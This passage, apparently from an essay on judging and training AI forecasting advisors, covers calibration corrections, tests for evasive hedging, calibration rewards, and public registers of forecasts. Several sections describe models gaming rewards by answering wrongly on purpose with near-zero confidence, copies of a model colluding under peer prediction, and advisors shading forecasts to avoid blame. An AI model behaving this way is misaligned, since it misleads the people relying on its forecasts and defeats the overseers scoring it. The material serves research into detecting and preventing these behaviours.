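The right correction can also depend on the questions. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. Pushing all its forecasts away from 50% would improve the DBnomics forecasts but make the Polymarket ones worse.

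For a one-off claim, the choice of correction can matter more than the choice of advisor. Setting a to √3 changes the 7% forecast for colds to 1.1% and the 8.8% forecast to 1.7%. A donor who requires at least a 3% chance would give to Intercept based on either original forecast, but not on either corrected one. The donor should therefore ask whether the company has already applied a correction, and which resolved questions justify it.

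The correction also can't recover what an evasive advisor has left out. It turns an evasive 35% into 26%, still far from the 7% that the evidence supports, and it leaves 50% unchanged. Alur and colleagues note that it makes a forecast worse if the original is on the wrong side of 50%.

Overconfidence can do more lasting damage than excessive doubt. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game with an imaginary AI assistant. Early on, the assistant expressed certainty about five wrong answers to one group and doubt about five right answers to another. In the rounds where its wording was reliable, the first group made good decisions 86% of the time and the second 98%. Each group had only 25 people, but the result is a reason not to push forecasts towards the extremes without good evidence of a drift.

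### Testing for evasion

The easiest test is to ask for a number. If the advisor refuses, the donor can ask whether the chance is above 3%, and then whether it is above 8%, since the donor may need only those answers to decide. An advisor that can answer neither question might have too little evidence, but it should be able to say what evidence is missing.

An auditor should then count how often the advisor answers exactly 50%. In Cho and Koshiyama's main test, 2% to 30% of answers were exactly 50%, depending on the model. They treated these answers as refusals and left them out of their main scores. Some may have been honest estimates, because reasonable estimates for the situations in the test ranged from 20% to 80%. But an auditor should look more closely at a model that answers 50% much more often than other capable models do on the same questions.

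Another test is to change details that should affect the answer. The donor could ask about colds as things stand, then ask again supposing that one mid-stage trial has succeeded, then that two have, and then that regulators have approved a product. An advisor that follows the evidence might answer 7%, 12%, 16% and 25%, while answers of 35%, 36%, 34% and 37% would suggest that it is staying near a safe number.

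Cho and Koshiyama ran a similar test, in which the evidence grew stronger over four steps. Five models' estimates moved in the wrong direction 27% to 47% of the time. The same models broke a simpler rule, that two events together can't be likelier than either one alone, in at most 10% of cases. They did respond to details in another experiment, where changing one sentence from favourable to unfavourable moved GPT-5.4's estimates by 20.5 points and Claude Sonnet's by 25.8. Cho and Koshiyama attribute the reversals to difficulty in updating consistently over several steps. Random variation could also cause some of them, so an auditor should average several answers at each step before suspecting evasion.

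This test doesn't work if the question contains the answer. When Cho and Koshiyama stated a base rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model repeated it exactly. An auditor needs cases where the advisor has to work out the number itself.

Vague wording can be checked against repeated answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, asked models factual questions and then sampled 20 more answers to each. They used the share of these that didn't contradict the original answer as a measure of the model's confidence. A judge model estimated how likely the original answer sounded from its wording alone. The score is

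1 − |how likely the answer sounds − the model's confidence|.

Yona and colleagues scored how closely the certainty a model expresses matches its own confidence, which they measured by how often its repeated answers contradict the original. An answer that sounds 80% likely but is contradicted by half of the repeated answers scores 0.7. They averaged the scores evenly over all levels of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. Without special instructions, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When told to express any uncertainty, the best reached 0.70, but its hedges were still only weakly related to its own confidence. On average, the instruction raised the share of questions that models declined to answer from 1% to 10%.

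For a forecast, the auditor could ask the advisor for an answer in words, then ask for a number in 20 new sessions. If the advisor says "it's hard to tell" but the numbers all fall between 5% and 9%, the words are evasive. If the numbers range from 5% to 60%, the words are a fair description. This comparison won't catch an advisor that has learned to say 35% every time, so the auditor also needs to vary the evidence.

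The most direct test keeps the evidence the same and changes the risk of blame. An auditor could give an advisor the same documents about a merger twice, saying once that the forecast is for a private exercise and once that a newspaper will publish it under the developer's name. An honest advisor would give the same probability both times. If the forecast for publication is consistently closer to 50%, or the advisor gives a number only in the private version, the difference can't come from the evidence.

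Nobody has yet run this exact experiment on forecasts, but two of Cho and Koshiyama's results are relevant. Changing the subject of a question from "a person" to "you" or "your friend" moved the answers of the two models tested by less than two points. Asking for advice had a much larger effect. In a small pilot with ten situations, seven models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend an action, and separately how strongly they would recommend the alternative. For six of them, the two ratings fell 13 to 69 points short of adding up to 100, so they tended not to recommend either option strongly. This could be evasion, but sometimes both options are poor. Probabilities for an event and its opposite have to add up to 100%, so an auditor who varies the risk of blame should ask for probabilities instead of recommendations.

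## Training models to state honest probabilities

Developers can reduce evasive hedging and false confidence by changing what they reward in training. A common reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "I don't know" also gets 0, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, which is more than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who bluff in exams where a blank scores nothing.

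Most benchmarks use the same marking, so a developer who picks the model with the highest score will tend to pick one that guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

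This reward also ignores any confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used it in *Beyond Binary Rewards* to train a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The model got 63% of the questions right, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points, the same as if it had claimed to be certain of every answer. On the question about colds, a model trained this way only has to answer "no" and gains nothing by working out whether the chance of a halving is 7% or 40%.

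### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), asks the model for an answer and for its confidence q that the answer is right. The reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The part subtracted is the Brier score of the stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average if the answer has a 30% chance | Average if it has an 80% chance |
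|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when the stated confidence is honest, that is, when q = p. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

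On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the calibration gap from 37 points to 3, while accuracy hardly changed, at 62.1%. On mathematics problems, the gap fell from 26 points to 10. The RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary model to do the same, its gap fell only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

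### When a wrong answer pays

The reward needs its correctness part because a model rewarded only for low squared error can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Subtracting the log score instead of the squared error creates a similar problem, even with the correctness part. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it is honest, its average reward is

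0.6 + 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.07.

A deliberately wrong answer given with near 0% confidence scores about 0. Giving the best answer with honest confidence scores higher only when that answer has more than a 65% chance of being right.

A bigger bonus for right answers lowers that threshold but can't remove it, because as p approaches zero, the honest model's expected log score shrinks more slowly than its expected bonus. With a bonus of 5, the wrong answer still has the higher expected reward whenever p is below about 1.8%. Squared error doesn't have this problem even with a bonus of 1, because an honest model's expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is always smaller than its expected bonus of p.

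In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models do learn to answer wrongly on purpose, a behavior they call confidence reward hacking. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model after training with different rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some documents removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
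|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus the log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus about a fifth of the log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Squared error alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the penalty for squared error reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This is what one would expect if the model gave up on questions where honest answers bring the least reward, and it did sometimes reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The effect varied with the questions, though, and the same penalty cut accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed it on another.

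Tan and colleagues also prove when a reward avoids the problem. A proper reward that rises with confidence in a right answer and falls with confidence in a wrong one gives no incentive to answer wrongly if, at a confidence near 0%, a right answer scores at least as high as a wrong one. RLCR meets this condition because both score 0. Doubling the squared error violates it because a right answer then scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0. The reduced log score meets it only if the developer rules out confidences below about 0.5%.

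Even a reward that passes this test may give the model too little incentive to guess. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting model with a reward equivalent to RLCR's, and the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Under that reward, a guess with an accurately stated 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. When the researchers added another point for each right answer, which raises that average to 0.0525, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

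A model that only gives a probability for a fixed event, such as colds falling by half, can't choose a wrong answer, so squared error alone is enough to train it to state honest probabilities.

A proper reward can still teach a model to hedge, because training never makes a model perfectly calibrated and some proper rewards penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the probability the model states. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, claiming 70% lowers the average reward by 0.055, while claiming 30% lowers it by only 0.032. Models trained with this kind of reward tended to be less confident than models trained with rewards that penalize underconfidence more. The squared error penalizes both mistakes equally.

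### Telling a model what errors cost

Telling a model the penalty for errors and letting it decide when to answer would take less compute than training it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried this with 11 leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of L, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 100 requires about 99% confidence.

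On school mathematics problems, the models almost never declined to answer, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model declined, although they got between 6% and 36% wrong. With a penalty of 100, even a 6% error rate means losing about 5 points per question on average. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply to an ambiguous question about salaries, then gave a wrong answer. Graduate-level science questions were the exception, with GPT-4o declining 5% of them when the prompt gave no penalty and 21% when the penalty was 100.

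Newer models respond more sensibly. Kalai and colleagues added similar instructions to SimpleQA questions for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the models declined to answer more often as the stakes rose. But at stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four would have scored better by declining every question.

Training with the penalty has a much larger effect than describing it. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −L for a wrong answer. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.3%, from 11.4% with no penalty, and hardly reduced right ones. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.8%, but the model declined 34% of the questions, and right answers fell from 88% to 63%. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 taught a smaller model to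 decline everything. A developer who punishes errors too heavily can therefore produce the evasive refusals that users complain about.

Training a model to state probabilities is more flexible than training it to decline, which builds in one threshold. A donor with a 3% threshold and a donor with an 8% threshold can both use the same 7% estimate. However, in Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison, models trained for a particular penalty scored better at that penalty than an RLCR-style model whose answers counted only when its confidence was above the level matching that penalty.

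### Training on real events

Most of these experiments used questions about facts or mathematics. To train a forecaster without waiting for events to happen, developers use a form of backtesting, in which the model predicts past events that occurred after its training data ended. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on prediction-market questions could match or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, with much better calibration. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained models of up to 14 billion parameters that could consult Wikipedia's revisions or news summaries.

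Prediction markets don't have enough questions for large-scale training, and most of their questions are yes-or-no, which a model can often get right by luck. Chandak and colleagues therefore made their own questions to train OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model. One language model wrote up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles, and gave each question an answer, a deadline and resolution criteria. A typical question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. Another language model removed about 60% of the questions, mostly because the article didn't clearly settle them. It then picked the best question from each article and rewrote any that gave away the answer. About 52,000 questions remained.

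The rewriting was necessary because more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. When the researchers trained a model on unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it had learned to look for giveaways. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, also reports that uncurated questions lowered performance. The model learned more from 10,000 fully filtered questions than from 30,000 with only the giveaways removed.

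Chandak and colleagues also had to keep later news out of the articles they gave the model, so they used archived monthly snapshots of news sites instead of a search engine, and only articles published at least a month before each question resolved. The test questions came from different news outlets and resolved between May and August 2025, after the release of the model they started from. On 302 of these questions, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model about 15 times as large. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, gpt-oss-120b was still clearly better.

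*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b using a Thinking Machines service. Mantic generated about 10,000 questions asking whether an event would happen before a given date, and its software researched each one in advance. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might happen and gave each a weight, which together determined the probability. Mantic used the Brier score as the reward because training was less stable with the log score.

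On questions from a Metaculus tournament, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. On this scale, always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The gain is about the same as giving the actual outcome a 69% probability on every question instead of 65%. Without the advance research and the scenario tools, training added only 3 points. Some of the gain may come from leakage, because the test questions were from the second quarter of 2025 but the training questions ran until December 2025. The model could have learned about later events that hinted at the answers.

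Training on events also requires many questions, because a single outcome can reinforce a less accurate probability. The usual method has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the model answers 10% once and 30% another time. Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the 10% answer scores better by 0.08 Brier points. One time in ten it happens, and the 30% answer scores better by 0.32. Over many such questions, the honest answer scores better by an average of 0.9 × 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.04.

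The size of each lead matters, but some versions of the method divide the scores in each group by their spread, which makes every lead count equally. If an event has a 10% chance, an answer of 0% would then beat an answer of 10% nine times out of ten and lose by the same margin the other time, so training would push the model towards 0%. With the division, the Brier score would reward exaggeration, much as the plain-distance score does. Chandak and colleagues and Mantic both left it out.

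### Questions that resolve too late

A developer training a model on a forecast about colds in 2040 has to base the reward on something other than the outcome, and the model could exploit each of the four main options.

| Signal | What it rewards | How a model could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from questions that resolve soon | Accurate probabilities on those questions | Learn shortcuts that work only on short-term questions |
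| Coherence penalty | Related probabilities that fit together | Give any coherent set, such as 35% for a halving and 65% against |
| Peer prediction | Reports that help to predict other models' reports | Follow a pattern that the other models share but that has nothing to do with the event |
| A judge's rating of the reasoning | Arguments that the judge finds sound | Argue more persuasively for the same number |

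Of these approaches, only transfer ties the reward to events, so the main issue is how well calibration carries over to other kinds of questions. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, where its calibration gap was 3 points. Across six other question sets, the gap averaged 21 points. That was much smaller than the 40 points before training and the 46 points after ordinary training, but still seven times the gap on HotpotQA. OpenForecaster's training also improved its calibration on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

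Even within forecasting, training a model on one kind of question can fail to improve its answers to another. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on open-ended questions, it didn't get better at yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training only on yes-or-no questions barely helped with open-ended ones. They therefore trained the final version of OpenForecaster on both.

None of these experiments scored a trained model on questions that took years to resolve, so they don't show that calibration carries over to distant events. OpenForecaster kept its advantage over the original model in each of the four test months, but it could read news from up to a month before each question resolved. The tests of general knowledge didn't involve the future. There is still little evidence for trusting a trained model's 7% forecast for 2040.

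Training on questions with short deadlines may not prepare a model for long-range forecasts. In the Metaculus tournament before Mantic's test, only 18.8% of similar questions resolved "yes". A model can score well on such questions by leaning towards "no", but that habit may be wrong for events that have fourteen years to happen. A model can also detect from a question's deadline that no outcome will grade its answer in time, and training on short deadlines doesn't penalise it for answering such questions differently. Developers could narrow the gap between short-range and long-range questions by including events that resemble the steps of a long project, such as drug approvals and the uptake of new vaccines.

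A coherence penalty can be applied to forecasts over any horizon, but it works best when added to a score based on outcomes. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained models to give several answers with a confidence for each. When only one answer could be right, the confidences had to add up to no more than 100%. A model could satisfy that rule by giving every answer 1%, so the reward also included correctness and the squared error. Yuan and colleagues found that penalizing inconsistency between related forecasts made the forecasts more consistent but no more accurate.

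Training on outcomes can itself improve coherence. OpenForecaster's coherence violations on questions with deadlines up to 2028 fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, according to the detailed results in the paper and the accompanying post, *OpenForecaster*. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19%. But violations on the simplest check, which compares a question with its negation, rose by 46% on the first measure and 37% on the second.

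In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, peer prediction recovered most of the accuracy that a deceptive model had lost. But training could worsen the method's known weakness with copies of one model. Suppose two copies both say "yes" whenever a question has an even number of words, and "no" otherwise. If the scorer has learned that their reports always match but not why, each report raises the predicted probability of the other from 50% to 100%. The copies then score ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per question, while the honest advisors in the earlier merger example averaged 0.013.

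An AI judge, like a human reviewer, should check specific facts and calculations rather than give an overall rating. Otherwise, a model that gives a probability of 35% when its evidence supports 7% could raise its rating by arguing more persuasively for 35%.

### Drifting from the truth unnoticed

*AI for AI for Epistemics*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a more general danger. As AI systems do more of the work of building tools that help people find out what is true, developers may optimise those tools very strongly for measures that only approximate the truth. The tools could then mislead people without anyone noticing. Forethought is less concerned about ordinary forecasting, where outcomes correct the errors, but its concern does extend to very long-run forecasts, which have a definite answer that nobody can check for years.

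AI judges could make the drift worse. If developers use each model to rate the reasoning of the next, small errors may grow. Suppose each judge rates pessimistic arguments slightly too highly, so that each new model's forecasts for distant projects are 10% lower than the last one's. After five rounds, a 7% forecast for colds would fall to 4.1%. The ratings could improve in every round, and no outcome before 2040 would reveal the mistake.

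Forethought gives an argument for this danger but no measurements, and says it has no clear picture of the solution. Developers could use one of its suggestions to test whether training on short-term questions is safe. They would take a model trained only on old text, train it further on questions that resolved within a year of its cutoff, and score its forecasts for the following decades. Talkie and similar models are probably too weak for this, but a stronger one would show whether training that improves one-year forecasts also improves twenty-year forecasts or makes them worse.

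## Reputation, public records and audits

A company that sells forecasts can lose customers long before its claims about 2040 can be checked, so its reputation gives it a reason to make those claims carefully. But this only helps if customers reward careful, honest forecasts, and economists who study professional forecasters have found that wanting to look well informed can lead people to hide what they know.

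### Looking well informed

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a forecaster who combines what everyone already expects with private evidence. Suppose everyone expects respiratory infections to fall by 10% by 2040, while an analyst's private evidence, taken alone, points to a fall of 30%. If the two are equally reliable, the analyst's honest forecast is 20%, halfway between them.

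A client who hears 20% and assumes the analyst is honest can work out that the private evidence pointed to 30%, because an honest forecast is halfway between 10% and the evidence. The client will later judge the analyst's talent by how close that evidence came to the truth. The analyst expects the truth to be around 20%, so wants the client to think that the evidence pointed to 20%. Forecasting 15% achieves this, because 15% is halfway between 10% and 20%. In general, if an honest forecast gives the private evidence a weight of w, the forecast that makes the best impression gives it a weight of w², which here is a quarter instead of a half.

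Clients who understand this will stop taking the forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the analyst then can't credibly reveal all the evidence. In one equilibrium, the analyst can only tell clients whether the evidence points above or below what they expected. The analyst's wish to seem a good forecaster therefore makes the forecasts less informative.

The analyst's incentive to shade forecasts disappears if the client commits beforehand to judging the analyst only by how close the forecast is to the outcome. For probabilities, an auditor can do the equivalent by announcing a proper scoring rule before seeing any forecasts.

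The model also assumes that forecasters don't know how good they are. Forecasters who do know have a reason to exaggerate how far they differ from the common view, because well-informed people tend to differ from it more. An AI company with private test results may have the same reason to exaggerate.

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) tested a simpler version on 94 people. A reporter saw the colour of a ball's shell and reported it to an evaluator, who then saw the colour of the ball's hidden core. For half the balls, the shell was certain to match the core, and for the other half it was uninformative. The evaluator estimated the chance that the shell had been informative, and the reporter earned more if that estimate was high. Reporters could lie only by calling an orange shell blue.

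When eight cores in ten are blue, a reporter who sees an orange shell should put the chance of an orange core at 43%. An evaluator who trusts the report should give an estimate of two-thirds if it matches the core and zero if it doesn't. The reporter therefore receives an average estimate of 0.43 × 0.67 = 0.29 by being honest and 0.57 × 0.67 = 0.38 by lying. When only six cores in ten are blue, the averages are 0.44 for honesty and 0.22 for lying.

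Reporters planned to be truthful 37% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but many reporters lied even in the second case, where honesty would have been the better strategy with a trusting evaluator. The actual evaluators weren't trusting, so honesty had only a slight advantage. Reporters did learn to tell the truth in the second case when they faced a computer that took their reports at face value. In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari advises people who judge experts to rate them on how accurate their advice turned out to be.

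### Herding and contests

Concern for reputation can also make forecasters copy one another. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) reviews a 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in which well-informed people tend to receive the same evidence. Agreement then looks like competence, so the second forecaster repeats the first one's view and ignores any evidence of their own.

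The evidence on financial analysts is mixed. Some studies found that inexperienced analysts herd more, which fits the theory, since they still have a reputation to earn. But two direct tests found that analysts give their private information too much weight. Closely clustered forecasts don't prove herding, because honest forecasters who share most of their evidence will also agree. A better test is to compare forecasts with their errors. If high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low, the forecasters are exaggerating. The opposite pattern suggests that they are shifting their forecasts towards the consensus.

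Advisors can be expected to exaggerate if only the winner of a contest gets attention. Suppose ten advisors all estimate that an event has a 70% chance. If they all report 70%, they tie, and each has a one in ten chance of winning. An advisor that reports 80% instead has a 70% chance of winning outright. If its rivals do the same, it has to go even higher. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because the contest rewards the best score in the group, not the best expected score.

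In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version, with a very large number of contestants, the analyst from the earlier example would forecast a 22.4% fall in infections. The honest forecast would be 20%, and the one that would impress a trusting client would be 15%. A leaderboard for AI advisors could encourage the same exaggeration if buyers look only at first place. Its organisers could publish every entry's average score with a margin of error, and name no winner when the gap between the top scores is within that margin.

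### How people judge confident advisors

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants to test whether people think less of advisors who admit doubt. They did when advisors said they were "not sure", but not when advisors gave a probability or a range of outcomes, or called one result more likely than another. When choosing between two advisors, people were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked hearing "probably" from an advisor who otherwise seemed confident.

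In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were generally more willing to adopt an advisor's forecast in place of their own if it came with a confidence interval. An AI company therefore has little commercial reason to replace a figure like 7% with vague words, at least if its advisor states the number without apologising for it.

Advisors may still be tempted to overstate their confidence, because doing so persuades people until someone checks the advice. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs with the help of an invented advisor. The advisor was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either right or wrong about the first five photographs. When participants could see the errors, they rated the confident but wrong advisor as the least credible of the four, and accuracy determined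 how far they followed the advice.

A second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether they could find out how accurate the advisor was. Those who got no feedback moved their estimates 93% of the way towards a confident advisor's and 60% of the way towards an unsure one's, and the advisor's accuracy made no difference. Others could give up one of the lottery tickets they were playing for to get feedback. Confidence made people less likely to check, with 35% of those with a confident advisor getting feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one.

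Anyone who asks about colds in 2040 is in the same position as the people who got no feedback. Users would learn at least something about the advisor's accuracy if they could see its record on resolved questions, free and next to the answer.

An advisor's reputation after a mistake also depends on how they expressed confidence. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared people who stated their confidence in words with people who showed it through their manner. Both made a good first impression. Once observers learned that the person had performed badly, they thought less of those who had stated their confidence than of cautious people, but they still preferred those who had only acted confident to cautious people. Tenney and colleagues' explanation is that observers cannot tie a tone of voice to a specific claim. This preference did not hold when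 the confident manner was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false.

None of these experiments used an AI advisor, though Zhou and colleagues' trivia game suggests that users react to an AI system's visible errors. If Tenney and colleagues' explanation carries over to AI advisors, a fluent report with 212 sources could impress readers the way a confident manner does, but only the 7% estimate commits the company to something that others can score.

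### One brand, many versions

Astral Codex Ten expects AI forecasters to benefit from being a "standardized branded product". Only a few clients can hire Nate Silver, but everyone can consult and cite the same AI system. However, everyone who relies on that system also shares its errors. If a thousand donors ask it about colds and it gives 7% when the evidence supports 3%, they will all be wrong in the same direction, whereas if each had asked a different expert, some of the experts' errors would have canceled out.

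A single brand name also covers a lot of variation. The forecast can change with the prompt and from one run to the next. The company may also replace the underlying model, the search tools or the calibration correction without changing the name, and any of these changes can alter the forecast.

A good record is therefore weaker evidence about the next version. Suppose an advisor has beaten a benchmark by 0.020 Brier points, with a standard error of 0.008, and suppose past updates have typically moved its lead up or down by 0.015. If the company releases a new version, the standard error for that version's lead is

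√(0.008² + 0.015²) = 0.017.

The old version's lead was two and a half standard errors above zero, but the new version's expected lead is barely more than one standard error above zero. Collecting more results for the old version can't reduce the uncertainty about the new version's lead below 0.015. The expected lead would be higher if updates usually bring improvements, but the company would need to show that they usually do.

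To compare the new version with the old one fairly, it is better to keep the old one running for a few months and give both the same unresolved questions. The new version's training data may contain the answers to the old questions.

AI advisors have a great advantage over human experts here because software can log every probability they give, while nobody can write down everything a consultant tells clients in conversation.

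### A register of claims

An auditor needs enough detail to score a claim and work out what produced it. The table shows what an entry for the colds forecast might contain, with illustrative wording for the question.

| Field | Entry for the colds forecast |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the number of respiratory infections per person in the United States be at least 50% below the baseline in any calendar year up to 2040? |
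| Resolution criteria | The survey to use, the baseline years, who decides, and what happens if nobody has collected the data |
| Date | The day in July 2026 when the system answered |
| Version | The underlying model, research software, search tools and any calibration correction |
| Prompt | The full text, the settings and the number of runs |
| Probability | 7%, with the result of each run if this is an average |
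| Reasons | The explanation, with saved copies of the 212 sources |
| Revisions | Each later figure, with its date and cause, next to the original |

The question needs this much care because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, halving the number of colds isn't the same as halving the number of people who catch one. If everyone who catches colds had one a year instead of two, the number of colds would halve, but just as many people would catch one.

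The register must also include every claim of the kind it covers. Otherwise, the company can record only the flattering ones. Suppose a company secretly runs ten advisors with no skill, and each makes five yes-or-no calls on events with even odds. The chance that at least one gets all five right is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, or 27%, and the company could then publish only that advisor's record.

Numbering the claims automatically would make gaps visible. For confidential claims, the company could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text, and reveal the text later. Anyone could then recalculate the code to confirm that the text hadn't changed. But the company could publish hashes of both a 5% forecast and a 95% forecast for the same event, then reveal only whichever proved more accurate, so the auditor needs to know how many hashed claims exist and be able to inspect the text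 of a random sample. The register should also include refusals.

Old figures have to remain visible after a revision. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2025) forecast 721 measles cases in the United States in 2026, with a 50% interval from 306 to 1,572. By January, the forecast in Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2026) had risen to 2,088, above the earlier interval. Metaculus dates each edition, so readers can see that the estimate nearly tripled in under three months because cases kept rising.

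An auditor can score such revisions by averaging the advisor's Brier score over time. Suppose the advisor gives a 7% chance that colds will halve, repeats it for twelve years, switches to 95% for the last two, and colds do halve. Its final forecast scores 0.0025, but its average over the fourteen years is 0.74, which reflects what most of its users heard.

### Checking the colds forecast before 2040

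The register could also include forecasts for events that should happen before a halving. The company would record the current chance of each event and how the main forecast would change if the event did or didn't happen. The numbers here are invented, but each row is consistent with a present forecast of 7%.

| Interim event | Chance | Forecast for colds if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
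| A broad preventative succeeds in a mid-stage trial by 2030 | 25% | 19% | 3% |
| A drug company starts a late-stage trial of one by 2032 | 15% | 27% | 3.5% |
| Regulators approve one by 2035 | 10% | 34% | 4% |
| Infections are down by a quarter in 2035 | 4% | 55% | 5% |

By 2031, an auditor could score the 25% forecast and check whether the company had revised its main forecast as promised. If the trial succeeded and the advisor raised its forecast only from 7% to 9%, the company would have to explain what else had changed. Even a good score on all of these events would leave the advisor's view of the last step untested.

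The best-measured indicators aren't always the most relevant. The October edition of Metaculus's outlook predicted a combined winter peak of 17.4 hospital admissions per 100,000 people for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, a common respiratory virus. The United States tracks these admissions far better than colds. But better vaccines for vulnerable people could halve admissions while everyone else caught as many colds as before.

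### Reliability tracking and trust lock-in

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes software that would collect past statements by public figures and organisations, date them, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then check each one, and the software would combine the results into ratings that users could inspect. Forethought estimates that assessing one person could cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

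Such ratings could reward people for making dull predictions or deleting embarrassing ones, so Forethought suggests also tracking who says interesting things and who deletes them. For vague claims, it suggests a weighted average over the plausible meanings. The auditor should average the scores, not the meanings. Suppose "possible" could equally well mean 10%, 30% or 50%. If the event doesn't happen, the three Brier scores average 0.117, while a plain 30% would have scored 0.090. If it does happen, they average 0.517, against 0.490. The vague claim scores 0.027 worse either way, which is the variance of the three meanings, so the advisor does better by giving a number.

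Forethought also outlines tests of AI systems' "epistemic virtue". These would score probabilities with proper scoring rules, penalise hedging that hides a commitment, and swap the names in a scenario to look for bias. For example, an auditor could ask an advisor how likely its own developer's new product is to succeed, then ask the same about a rival's product with identical details. Forethought would vary the tests periodically so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

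The hardest part may be getting people to use and believe the ratings. Companies that score badly have a reason to attack them, set up more lenient ones, or sue. To address this, Forethought proposes publishing the method and making individual assessments open to inspection.

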